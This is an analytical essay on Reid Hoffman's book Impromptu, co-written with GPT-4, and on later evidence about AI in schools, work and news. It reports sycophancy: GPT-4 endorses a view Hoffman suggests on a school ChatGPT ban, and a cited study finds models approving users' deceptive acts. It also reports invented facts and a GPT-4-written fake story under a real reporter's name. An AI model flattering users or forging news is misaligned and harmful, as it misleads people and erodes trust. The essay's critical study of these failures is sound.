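# Impromptu: Reid Hoffman's 2023 book written with GPT-4

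## How Hoffman wrote a book with GPT-4

*Impromptu: Amplifying Our Humanity Through AI* (2023) is a short book by the American investor Reid Hoffman. He wrote it with GPT-4, OpenAI's AI model, in the months before its public release. Hoffman's prose alternates with his questions and the model's answers. His main claim, which he calls amplification, is that AI under human direction extends what people can do and need not replace them. Hoffman co-founded the professional network LinkedIn and is a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock. He was one of OpenAI's first funders and sat on Microsoft's board when the book came out. The Computer History Museum's *Humanity + AI* (2023) describes him as a former member of OpenAI's board.

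GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It replies to a prompt, which is whatever the user types, by adding one piece of text at a time, each chosen as a plausible continuation. Hoffman illustrates this with the Gettysburg Address. He bets that if someone asks the older ChatGPT for the speech's fifth sentence, it will give the ninth, because other texts quote the ninth so often. GPT-4 numbered the first five sentences in its reply and correctly identified the fifth.

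A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. Hoffman dislikes the word because he thinks it covers too much, and he distinguishes four kinds: plain nonsense, plausible errors, replies that seem to claim capacities the model lacks, such as emotion, and falsehoods that a user requests to mislead people. He thinks plausible errors are probably the worst because they are hard to spot. Claims to emotion appear in Impromptu, mostly without comment.

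### From a light-bulb joke to an audiobook

Hoffman traces his enthusiasm for GPT-4 to July 2022, when he already had access to it. He likes light-bulb jokes, so he asked it how many restaurant inspectors it takes to change a light bulb. GPT-3 had answered, "Only one, but the light bulb has to want to change," which is the punchline of an old joke about psychologists. GPT-4 gave a straight answer first, then a joke in which it takes four inspectors, three to handle the ladder and the bulbs and one to write a citation for using the wrong wattage. Hoffman then asked it to try again in the styles of Jerry Seinfeld and Ludwig Wittgenstein.

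Hoffman was struck that the joke was actually about inspectors and drew on what restaurant owners complain about. He concedes that it is probably not the best possible joke on the subject, and that the "factual" answer was wrong too, since inspectors don't do repairs. One reply from each model is weak evidence that the newer one is better, and GPT-4's reply is labeled "edited for length." But it is easy to believe that the comparison excited Hoffman.

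Some weeks later he proposed the book to GPT-4. The reply was yes, and it described GPT-4 as "curious" about how humans perceive it and as having ideas of its own to share. Hoffman lets this pass as banter, although by his own list it looks like a hallucination, because it claims an inner life that he says the model does not have.

Hoffman still hesitated, because the field was moving so fast that any book on AI would be obsolete before he had written it. So he called the book a "travelog," an informal record of one route among many, "subjective and decidedly not definitive." A travelog can go out of date without having failed, and it doesn't have to be systematic. *Impromptu* isn't systematic. It covers education, creativity, justice, journalism, social media, the transformation of work, Hoffman's own work, hallucinations, public intellectuals and "Homo techne," his name for humans as the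 species defined by making and using tools.

Hoffman says he settled on the plan about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor. He kept adding news as he wrote, and the creativity chapter cites research that appeared in early March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14. The next day, Hoffman tweeted to announce what was, as far as he knew, the first book written with it. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the tweet under the title *First book written with GPT-4?* Dallepedia LLC published the book.

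He also made personalized copies, each with prompts about its recipient. In the interview *Why Reid Hoffman believes A.I. should stand for ‘amplification intelligence’* (Fortune, 2023), he admitted that one copy contained a playlist with three nonexistent songs. He hadn't checked it because he assumed GPT-4 would get something that simple right.

Hoffman used AI to copy his voice for the audiobook, which came out in November 2023. In a blog post, *AI voice synthesis tech 🤝 Impromptu* (2023), he explained that he had never found time to record one himself, so he tried two systems. Vall-E, a research system from Microsoft, turned the book's text directly into speech after he supplied some podcasts as samples. The Ukrainian start-up Respeecher used 120 minutes of Hoffman talking and a recording of a professional actor named Scott reading the whole manuscript. Its software then made Scott's reading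 sound like Hoffman. Hoffman thought Vall-E sounded more like him but put pauses and emphasis in odd places, while the Respeecher version had better intonation but resembled him less. In the Vall-E recording, GPT-4's answers have a different, invented voice, as he told the podcast Masters of Scale in *Reid Hoffman confronts the AI critics*. He released the audiobook this way, as he had printed GPT-4's replies in the book, to show amplification as well as describe it.

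### Choosing and cutting

Hoffman cut and selected a good deal of the material in the dialogues, though they look like transcripts. He is mostly open about this. Several replies are labeled "edited for length." The education chapter reads as one long conversation, with follow-up questions and thank-yous, until Hoffman mentions that he "culled" the prompts and answers from several sessions.

The chapter on public intellectuals consists largely of imaginary interviews, such as one in which the economists Elinor Ostrom and Friedrich Hayek discuss how AI might help groups cooperate. For each interview he printed, Hoffman typically had GPT-4 generate a dozen from similar prompts. For the social media chapter, he spent about an hour asking GPT-4 for video titles in the style of the YouTube star MrBeast. In the five prompts he prints, he asked for a total of 91 titles, of which he prints five. He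 notes that GPT-4's responses were fairly generic much of the time.

Hoffman reports some of GPT-4's failures without printing the answers. When he asked it what could improve schools on a large scale, the answers became "drenched in hallucination and incoherence," and he turned to human experts.

Hoffman's prompts also shaped the replies. He sets word limits, asks for a "less wooden" style and, in one question about the effect of AI on artists, tells GPT-4 to leave out caveats like "there is no definitive answer". A firm tone in a reply may therefore be something he asked for. He compares himself to a film director who coaxes an actor through several takes and keeps the best one. That is a fair description of how the book came about, so the printed replies show what a patient user could get out of GPT-4 in early 2023 but give little idea of how often it produced replies that good.

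Hoffman also had help from people. In the acknowledgments, he thanks the teams at OpenAI and Microsoft, and 24 people by name for advice, feedback and expertise. According to his website, two of the 24 have co-written other books with him: Chris Yeh had already worked on *Blitzscaling* and *The Alliance*, and Greg Beato later co-wrote *Superagency*. The acknowledgments don't list what each person did, so it is impossible to tell how much of the prose between the prompts Hoffman wrote alone.

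A second note follows in GPT-4's name. It thanks Hoffman for the invitation to "co-author" the book, calls his intelligence and foresight "truly impressive," and includes a light-bulb joke about how many people he knows.

### "Is it fair to say?"

The compliment is harmless there, but the same tendency matters more when Hoffman asks GPT-4 what it thinks about a current political question. In the education chapter, he asks it to summarize some benefits and drawbacks of New York City public schools' recent ban on ChatGPT.

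The reply listed three possible benefits of the ban and three possible drawbacks, with no judgment about which outweighed the other. The ban might prevent misuse, protect the privacy and autonomy of students and teachers, and preserve the human side of education. But it might also deprive students and teachers of a valuable resource, hold back ChatGPT's improvement as an educational technology, and cut the city's schools off from global trends.

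Hoffman thanked GPT-4 for "such a balanced summary" and then asked whether it was "fair to say" that, in its view, the ban did more harm than good. The answer was "Yes, that is a fair summary of my perspective," with the caveats that other perspectives existed and that the ban might not be permanent.

Hoffman then asked who "my" referred to and why anyone should care. GPT-4 described a viewpoint generated by "a form of advanced computational math" from the information and criteria available to it. It added that people might still find this viewpoint useful as a new way of looking at a problem, as additional feedback, or as a challenge to a prevailing view. Hoffman replied that he enjoyed GPT-4's perspective for all those reasons.

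The verdict against the ban had little support. GPT-4 had not weighed benefits against drawbacks; Hoffman supplied the conclusion and invited it to agree. A few lines later he did the same thing, asking for an argument "with objective data" for why schools must respect and elevate teachers if GPT is to work in them, and GPT-4 provided one.

Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. It probably comes partly from training, because developers refine chatbots using human ratings, and people like answers that take their side. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more than humans did, even when the user had described deceiving or manipulating someone. In their experiments, participants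 who got flattering replies became surer that they were in the right and rated those replies as better. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said this was partly because it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

All of this concerns later models, and one exchange can't show that the GPT-4 of 2022 and 2023 was doing the same thing. It might have answered against the ban however the question was worded. A simple test would be to ask in a new session whether it is fair to say that the ban does more *good* than harm, but the book doesn't include this check. If the model agreed with both wordings, it would have no view worth quoting. If it gave the same verdict under both over many tries, it would have a stable leaning, though that could still come from its training text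 or its developer's choices.

Elsewhere in the book, GPT-4 does challenge Hoffman a little. It raised so many worries about artists that he asked whether it was anxious. When he celebrated longer lives and smartphones, it replied that not everyone shares in those benefits. But these were mild additions to his case, and when he asked a leading question about the school ban, GPT-4 gave the answer he had suggested.

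Hoffman calls GPT-4 "a very sophisticated prediction machine" and says repeatedly that it is not conscious. For the first few pages he puts words like "knowledge" in quotation marks, then drops the marks because he considers such words useful metaphors, like "selfish" in Richard Dawkins's phrase "the selfish gene." He defends "perspective" in particular because it conveys that GPT-4's behavior is not entirely fixed, consistent or predictable. But an inconsistent perspective is poor support for a view about school policy, and in the education chapter the word is closer to its ordinary meaning.

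In the journalism chapter, GPT-4 repeatedly wrote that news organizations would still need human journalists, and Hoffman himself grants that a cynic could take these remarks for "blandly collegial brushoffs from a shrewdly flattering machine intelligence." He disagrees for reasons of his own, which don't depend on what GPT-4 wrote: it can't go to the scene of a fire, or win the trust of a source at the statehouse over time. He came closer to the cynic's view two months after publication, when Fortune's interviewers asked whether the model makes things up because it aims to please. "Fundamentally, that," he said, adding that its developers were also trying to train it to be truthful.

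### Author and owner

Hoffman told the same interviewers that he had wanted to write the first book about AI with an AI as co-author. The title page reads "by Reid Hoffman with GPT-4," and his website calls GPT-4 the "author's co-pilot," which is the most accurate of the three descriptions. GPT-4 produced a large share of the words, including nearly everything in the imaginary interviews, but Hoffman chose the subjects and decided what to print, and only he can answer for the book. GPT-4 can fairly be called an author of part of it only if authorship doesn't require taking responsibility for the text.

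The copyright notice at the front of *Impromptu* reserves all rights to Dallepedia LLC and forbids anyone to reproduce any portion without permission, apart from brief quotations in reviews. Although copyright law has to distinguish between human and AI writing, the notice treats Hoffman's paragraphs and GPT-4's the same.

In the creativity chapter of *Impromptu*, a reply from GPT-4 raised the question of whether AI-generated works belong to the user, the developer or the public domain. Hoffman put the subject off, and when he returned to it, he asked only whether OpenAI could claim money from a screenplay that began with one of GPT-4's ideas. The short answer was no, which he called good news. He did not ask whether the output might belong to nobody.

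In January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that copyright can protect AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). That can happen when a person's own work remains perceptible in the output, or when a person arranges the output creatively. With current technology, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control," according to the report, as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025).

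One of the Office's examples was an AI-generated picture of a cat in a robe. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the system supplied the cat's breed, pose and expression, as well as a human hand, none of which the prompt had specified.

The interview between Ostrom and Hayek is a similar case in prose. Hoffman's prompt was a single sentence naming the two economists and a topic, and the model wrote everything they say. Picking the best of a dozen versions probably doesn't make the text copyrightable, because the Office also rejected arguments based on repeated prompting. Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* notes that human authors don't lose protection by using AI as an aid, so Hoffman's own prose should be protected. His selection and ordering of the exchanges may well count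 as creative arrangement. "All rights reserved" therefore looks sound for the book as a whole but doubtful for many of GPT-4's individual replies. This is an inference from general guidance, and a court could see particular passages differently.

In March 2025, a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. Hoffman's position is much stronger than that of Stephen Thaler, who had named his machine as the sole author of a picture, because Hoffman's name is on the cover and his own writing appears throughout the book. Hoffman has also made the question less pressing by giving the text away. The notes to his *AI Audiobook of Impromptu* (2023) direct listeners to a free PDF of the entire book.

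## What the book says about education and work, and what happened since

In the education chapter of *Impromptu*, Hoffman puts his hopes in teachers more than in software. He concedes that quite a few education technology companies paid for randomized trials and found that their products made no difference. American schools' spending per pupil has also roughly doubled since 1980, after inflation, without gains for the children of low-income parents. Experts he trusts, such as Andreas Schleicher of the OECD, told him that the fastest-improving school systems use technology to get good instruction to teachers, and through them to students. So he asks whether LLMs can do more for teachers than earlier technology did.

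Hoffman illustrates the stakes of education with two fatherless boys from Baltimore, both named Wes Moore. One boy's grandparents spent their savings to send him to a private military academy, and he became governor of Maryland. The other is serving a life sentence for murder. Hoffman wonders how much would have changed if they had swapped schools, but he doesn't claim to know.

### Two teachers and a calculator

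Steven Mintz, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, had been teaching for four decades when ChatGPT came out. Within months he required his seminar students to write their essays with it. They brought their prompts and ChatGPT's replies to class for discussion, and handed in each final paper with a log of the changes they had made to ChatGPT's text. Mintz reasoned that if ChatGPT can do a job as well as a person, people should learn to go beyond its work rather than duplicate it.

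Cherie Shields, who teaches English at a public high school, told the New York Times that she learned about ChatGPT on a Friday and was using it by Monday. Grading a batch of eighty essays takes her about a week. When she tried ChatGPT on one student's essay, it listed some strengths, then pointed out rough transitions and the lack of a thesis. She planned to have students get this kind of feedback immediately and revise before she saw the essay. She urged her colleagues to stop calling it cheating and think of it as assistance.

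Both ideas are sensible, but the book gives no results for either. Hoffman describes what two enthusiasts did in the first few months, and he admits that they don't represent most of their profession. Mintz's log would show how much a student changed, but not whether the student could have written a decent essay alone. Shields's plan depends on students reading the feedback and revising their work themselves, even though the same chatbot will revise it for them.

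Hoffman also compares LLMs to pocket calculators. When calculators became cheap enough for schools in the mid-1970s, many parents and teachers worried that students would lose math skills and cheat. By 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics was recommending them at all grade levels, and many states now require them for certain tests. The comparison fairly shows that schools can panic about a tool and later accept it. But a chatbot can do a whole assignment rather than one step of a problem, and it can make mistakes that a calculator wouldn't. When Hoffman proposed the comparison, GPT-4 responded that it only "partially" agreed. One reason was that students may need to check an LLM's output.

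In May 2023, two months after *Impromptu* came out, New York City schools chancellor David Banks dropped the ban on ChatGPT that Hoffman had discussed with GPT-4. Banks wrote in Chalkbeat, an education news site, that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers. His decision favored Hoffman's side of the policy argument, though nobody yet had good evidence about how chatbots affected learning.

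### Scripted lessons in Kenya

Hoffman's largest ambitions are for Africa, where, according to his figures, more than 300 million children are out of school by age fifteen. His model is Bridge International Academies, a chain of low-cost private schools whose parent company is now called NewGlobe. Staff in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote lesson scripts that teachers in Kenya delivered from tablets. The scripts specified what to say, when to praise a pupil and when to erase the blackboard.

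In *Can Education be Standardized?* (2022), Gray-Lobe, Keats and colleagues, including Michael Kremer, the Nobel laureate Hoffman names, measured how this affected pupils. They studied a lottery that offered 10,000 two-year scholarships to Bridge schools and drew more than 25,000 applicants. Because the lottery was random, winners and losers should have been alike at the start. Winning made a child about one-third more likely to enroll at Bridge, and the researchers used that difference to estimate the effect of enrolling.

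After two years at Bridge, primary pupils had learned as much as Kenyan pupils normally learn in 2.89 years, and pre-primary children as much as they normally learn in 3.48 years. Hoffman reports "more than three years" of learning in two, which is right for the younger children and slightly too high for the older ones. The extra 0.89 years in primary school equals 0.81 standard deviations in test scores, enough to lift a pupil from the middle of the class to roughly the top fifth. The weakest pupils gained most, and the researchers found no sign that rote memorization explained the results.

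These effects are very large, but the lottery measured the effect of attending a Bridge school, and the scripts were only one part of that. Bridge had 20 pupils per teacher in its primary classes, compared with 34 in public schools. It also had a longer school day and more Saturday classes, and head teachers checked on every teacher twice a day. People wrote the scripts, and no language model was involved.

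Hoffman thinks the key was "enthusiastic engagement from teachers," and cites a fall in absenteeism to less than 1 percent, compared with about 45 percent in nearby public schools. Close supervision could explain much of the fall. Teachers checked in and out of lessons on their tablets, and Gray-Lobe and colleagues report that Bridge had replaced many teachers in the year before the study, a sizable share of whom it had chosen to let go. Its teachers earned between a fifth and a third of what public school teachers did. In *Civil society organisations highlight limitations of new study on Bridge International Academies* (2022), published by the human rights group GI-ESCR, campaigners warned governments that some people would use the findings to justify for-profit schools and scripted teaching.

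Hoffman asked GPT-4 how it could extend the Bridge tablets to tens of millions of students. It proposed analyzing the existing scripts and test scores for common difficulties, writing new lessons for each region, and translating between teachers' and students' languages. Some of this may well work, but the Kenyan results are weak evidence for it. Bridge gave every class in a grade the same lesson, and its staff revised the scripts using 250,000 test scores every ten days, whereas GPT-4's plan would vary the lessons for different students and places.

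### When an AI tutor helps

Better evidence came from trials of language models themselves. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run for the World Bank in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. About half of the eligible first-year senior secondary students, who are typically 15, volunteered for an after-school English program, and the researchers randomly chose participants from the volunteers. The program offered twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Pairs of students shared a computer and used Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4.

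After three days of training, teachers opened each session with a prompt that told Copilot to act as a tutor and discouraged it from just giving answers. They then walked around the room to keep students on task. Students who had won places scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English at the end, enough to move an average student to about the 59th percentile. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the regular year-end English exam, which covered much more than the program had.

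The paper equates the program's overall gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That comparison depends on how little students there usually learn in a year. The overall score also includes questions about AI and digital skills, which students would pick up by using Copilot. The trial also can't separate the effect of Copilot from that of the 18 hours of supervised English practice that came with it. A third group practicing for the same time without AI would have made this possible. Still, the year-end exam result is impressive for six weeks with a free chatbot, frequent power cuts and two students to a screen.

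*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a more worrying result from a high school in Turkey. Nearly a thousand students practiced math under one of three conditions. Some had only their usual materials. Others had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints and withhold the answer. Both tutors used GPT-4. According to the study's early draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, GPT Base improved students' performance during practice by 48 percent and GPT Tutor by 127 percent.

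The researchers then gave all the students an exam without the AI tutors. Students who had practiced with GPT Base scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without AI. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm, but its users lost the large advantage they had shown in practice. The researchers concluded that students had used GPT Base as a crutch, getting more practice problems right but learning less from them.

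Amplification, as Hoffman uses it, means what a person can do with AI. In a job that may be all that matters, but a school also has to care about what students can do without it. Mintz's students might write better essays with ChatGPT every week and become worse writers. This is the main danger in Hoffman's education chapter, and he barely considers it. Mintz's class discussions and change logs may prevent it by making students think about the text, but only a test without ChatGPT would show whether they work.

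The difference in results between Nigeria and Turkey probably has a lot to do with how students used the model. In Nigeria they had tutoring prompts and a teacher in the room, which fits Hoffman's emphasis on teachers. So does an American trial, cited by De Simone and colleagues, in which Wang and colleagues (2024) gave AI help to human math tutors. Students whose tutors had this help were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. But the Nigerian and Turkish trials also differed in subject, program length and what the comparison group was doing, so they can't establish that good prompts and supervision are enough.

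A newer model wouldn't necessarily fix the problem, since students can rely even more on a chatbot that solves every problem correctly. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 review that pooled many studies, found no reliable difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT. Worries about shortcuts have kept growing. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports on a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, and quotes a researcher, Rismanchian, who fears that "cognitive surrender" is spreading from math word problems to writing and science.

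The Nigerian results also complicate Hoffman's hope of helping the most disadvantaged. All groups gained, but students who already had better grades and those from better-off families gained more. Girls, who had started behind, gained more than boys. At Bridge, the weakest pupils had gained most. An open-ended chatbot may be more useful to students who know what to ask, a skill that a fixed lesson doesn't require.

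### Sales, law and consulting

In the chapter on work, Hoffman is more willing to predict that some people will lose out. He expects AI to create new jobs and industries, as earlier technologies did, but also to eliminate some blue- and white-collar jobs. He wants governments and companies to pay for retraining and safety nets. He then discusses three professions.

In sales, Hoffman expects AI to do the preparation that many salespeople skip, such as researching a buyer and tailoring the pitch, while humans build the relationship and read emotional cues. Many people enter the business by making cold calls and messaging strangers, and AI would make each of them more effective. Because buyers "only have so much money," he expects this to reduce the number of jobs, though the salespeople who remained would sell more and probably earn more.

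Hoffman is more optimistic about lawyers, perhaps because both his parents were lawyers and he knows how dull the work can be. He thinks AI could search patents and evidence and flag problems in long contracts, which could make lawyers, who are often unhappy, happier. But he doesn't apply his reasoning about sales here. If software reads the contracts, a firm may need fewer lawyers unless cheaper legal work brings in many more clients. GPT-4 suggested that lawyers would have more opportunities because they could spend their time on complex work, but Hoffman didn't ask where that work would come from.

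Hoffman expects AI to take over much of the "grunt work" that consulting analysts and associates do, including web searches and drafting slides. Firms could no longer charge clients ten times a young analyst's salary for work that AI can do. Consultants with unconventional ideas would have more time for them, and the rest would suffer.

Hoffman then raises a good objection himself, asking how the next generation of partners will learn the craft if firms stop hiring large numbers of graduates to do the basic tasks. He puts the question to GPT-4, and the suggestions it generates are simulated cases, virtual coaching and personalized learning plans. Hoffman likes the idea of simulations and thinks they might help with some refinement.

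Simulations could plausibly teach a junior consultant a good deal, but they don't give a firm a reason to hire one. Clients used to pay for the work through which juniors learned, which more or less covered the cost of training them. With that work gone, the firm has to pay for both the training and the trainee's salary, and a competitor can then hire the trainee away. When Hoffman asked GPT-4 how to train entry-level analysts, he assumed firms would still employ them.

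### Fifty percent more productive

The book's best-known number is in the creativity chapter, where Hoffman writes that MIT researchers reported two studies in early March 2023 in which writers and programmers "both saw 50 percent gains in productivity" with AI and were more satisfied. According to a footnote, the studies had not yet been peer-reviewed. Hoffman doesn't name the studies, but his description fits two experiments from that winter.

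For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang of MIT gave more than 400 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own fields, such as press releases and delicate emails. Half got access to ChatGPT for a second task. In the version that *Science* published, the ChatGPT group took 40 percent less time, and independent graders rated their work 18 percent higher. They also enjoyed the task more.

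In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Sida Peng and colleagues asked 95 programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished in about 71 minutes on average, 56 percent less time than the others, who took about 161. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, and the fourth was at MIT.

"50 percent" is a reasonable rounding, but it does not distinguish time saved from output gained. Someone who needs 40 percent less time can do about 67 percent more tasks in an hour, and the programmers with Copilot could likewise have more than doubled their output. Hoffman's number is therefore modest as an estimate of output gained. The larger problem is that both experiments used short, self-contained tasks with clear instructions, while most jobs also involve deciding what to do, waiting for colleagues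 and checking their work.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested how GPT-4 affected the work of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants using it worked about 25 percent faster and produced better work, and the weaker performers improved most. On a business problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong, those using it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. Hoffman was right that AI could do much of an analyst's work, but analysts still needed enough judgment to notice when it had failed.

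Later studies followed programmers outside the laboratory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the company didn't undo a larger share of them. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

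These findings are compatible because a programmer can write twice as much code while the company still has to review it, decide what to release and find people who want it. Hoffman's claim about individual productivity has held up very well for programmers, but his broader economic hopes depend on those later steps, where the gains so far look much smaller.

### The missing juniors

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to compare employment in jobs with high and low exposure to AI. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people mostly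 use AI to automate tasks, and pay changed much less than employment.

Technology companies might also have stopped recruiting because interest rates rose in 2022 and they had hired too many people during the pandemic. The Stanford economists tried to rule this out by comparing jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same company, and by checking that the pattern remained when they excluded technology firms. A general hiring slump is therefore unlikely to explain all of it, though companies might still have cut junior programmers for reasons unrelated to AI.

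By contrast, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), from the Budget Lab at Yale, found no discernible disruption in the American labor market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Young workers in highly exposed jobs are a small part of that market, so both findings can be true. The data for both end in 2025, before companies had the much more capable AI agents of 2026.

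Hoffman's worry about juniors therefore looks well founded, although he was writing about consultants and the clearest declines were among young software developers and customer service workers. His forecast of fewer but better-paid salespeople is harder to judge, because a general measure of exposure to AI doesn't show how many salespeople there are or what they earn. Finding out whether lawyers are happier would take repeated surveys that also included people who wanted to become lawyers but couldn't find a first job.

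## Journalism, creative work and GPT-4's errors

Hoffman begins his discussion of journalism with the industry's decline. More than 2,200 local American newspapers have closed since 2005, and over 40,000 newsroom employees have lost their jobs. He also expects AI to make disinformation cheaper. He advises news organizations to work faster, engage readers better and "flood the zone" with truth, and he thinks they need AI to do all three.

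The simplest argument for using AI in journalism is speed. It can search public records for stories, follow social media, transcribe interviews and draft headlines, while editors still check what they publish. Hoffman worked this way himself when he asked GPT-4 for important stories that news organizations had broken with AI's help. Within seconds he had a list that was mostly right but contained some errors. He wanted it only as a rough guide to what to ask next and checked it with Google and Wikipedia, which seems a sensible way to use an unreliable source.

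### News that answers questions

Hoffman noticed that asking GPT-4 one question made him want to ask ten more, and he imagines news sites engaging readers by letting them ask questions in the same way. Readers could ask the *Wall Street Journal* for hundred-word summaries of its most-read technology stories, or ask the *New York Times* to argue against that day's Paul Krugman column using only its own archive. Journalists would still do the reporting. He thinks letting readers ask questions would also build trust, because they could check a newspaper against its own past work.

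Hoffman uses the phrase "flood the zone" in reply to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, who said that the way to deal with the media was to flood the zone "with shit." Hoffman wants accurate information to be just as hard to avoid. He proposes a "Fact Check" button on every article, which would send the text to an outside organization. Its AI would check the statistics, supply background on the people quoted and look for fake images or recordings. He compares the result to the nutrition label on a can of soup.

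Deciding whether a statistic has enough context is partly a matter of judgment, unlike measuring the salt in soup, and AI can get it wrong too. Many people also probably wouldn't press the button because, as Hoffman concedes, they want fake news that supports what they already believe.

To show the problem newsrooms face, he prints a story he says he saw recently. It carries the byline of Anton Troianovski, a real *New York Times* correspondent. In it, Vladimir Putin goes on state television to call ChatGPT and similar tools "weapons of mass destruction" and demands that the leaders of the United States and China ban them. Some experts welcome the call, and others think it hypocritical given Putin's record. An Estonian official says Putin is the last person who should lecture anyone about disinformation.

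Hoffman then reveals that GPT-4 wrote the story in seconds. The trick works because the story reads like careful reporting and includes skeptics who question Putin's motives. But Hoffman doesn't print his prompt, so readers can't tell how many of the details he supplied. He also doesn't mention that he has put a real reporter's name on an invented story, which is one of the more harmful things a forger could do with GPT-4.

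### How well chatbots handle the news

Some publishers, including the *Washington Post*, have since built chatbots that answer from their own articles. Many people ask a general chatbot instead. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), 10 percent of people in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used chatbots for news. Trust in news had fallen to 37 percent, the lowest since 2015. Ponsford's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026) reports a higher rate from a survey by Ofcom, the British media regulator.

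The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test such answers for its 2025 report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. Sourcing problems, such as missing sources or sources that didn't support the claim, were the most common, at 31 percent. Twenty percent of answers had significant problems with accuracy.

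Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the other three. The raters may have been strict, because they worked for broadcasters, which compete with chatbots for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their work. Even so, a 20 percent rate of serious inaccuracy would be intolerable in a newspaper.

The test was fairly close to Hoffman's proposal, because each prompt asked the chatbot to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France program as fact. Its link led to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information. A publisher's own chatbot might do much better, because it could exclude satire and link only to real pages. It would still need to distinguish jokes from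 reports and old stories from current ones.

The results also weaken the case for the fact-check button, because the chatbots did worst on fast-moving stories, where readers would have most reason to press it. Leaving sourcing aside, 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had significant problems, compared with 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake.

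Tests from 2026 are more encouraging. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that every chatbot caught that falsehood. According to Huo (2026) in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*, the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

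This supports part of Hoffman's idea, since much of a fact-check button's job would be to recognize known falsehoods. Providing the right context is harder. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got their facts right but still made conspiracy theories look more respectable than they deserved.

### The errors Hoffman caught, and two he missed

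Hoffman prints several of GPT-4's mistakes. Asked to describe the personal brand of Ben Casnocha, Hoffman's co-author on two books, GPT-4 credited Casnocha with *Bold*, which is by Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler. It named Paul English, a founder of the travel site Kayak, as a founder of "the blogging platform, TripAdvisor." English didn't found TripAdvisor, which isn't a blogging platform. GPT-4 also wrote that M-Kopa, a Kenyan solar company, used AI in customer service, but Hoffman could find no article about this. Elsewhere it gave him fake links and invented details about his own podcast.

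Most of these are plausible errors, the kind Hoffman considers worst. Users are most likely to notice them on subjects they already know well, where they need the least help. Hoffman easily caught the error about *Bold* because he knows Casnocha well, but he had never heard of M-Kopa, and a web search left him unsure.

In a longer example, errors survived a fact-check. For the journalism chapter, Hoffman asked GPT-4 how much information the world produced each day in 2022, telling it to use real sources and "please don't make stuff up." GPT-4 started from a forecast by the research firm IDC of about 175 zettabytes in 2025. (A zettabyte is a thousand exabytes, and an exabyte is a billion gigabytes.) It assumed linear growth since 2020 and calculated 374.4 exabytes a day for 2022. It added that one exabyte could stream Netflix for 86 million years. Hoffman wrote that he had fact-checked the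 reply and that it "appears to be correct."

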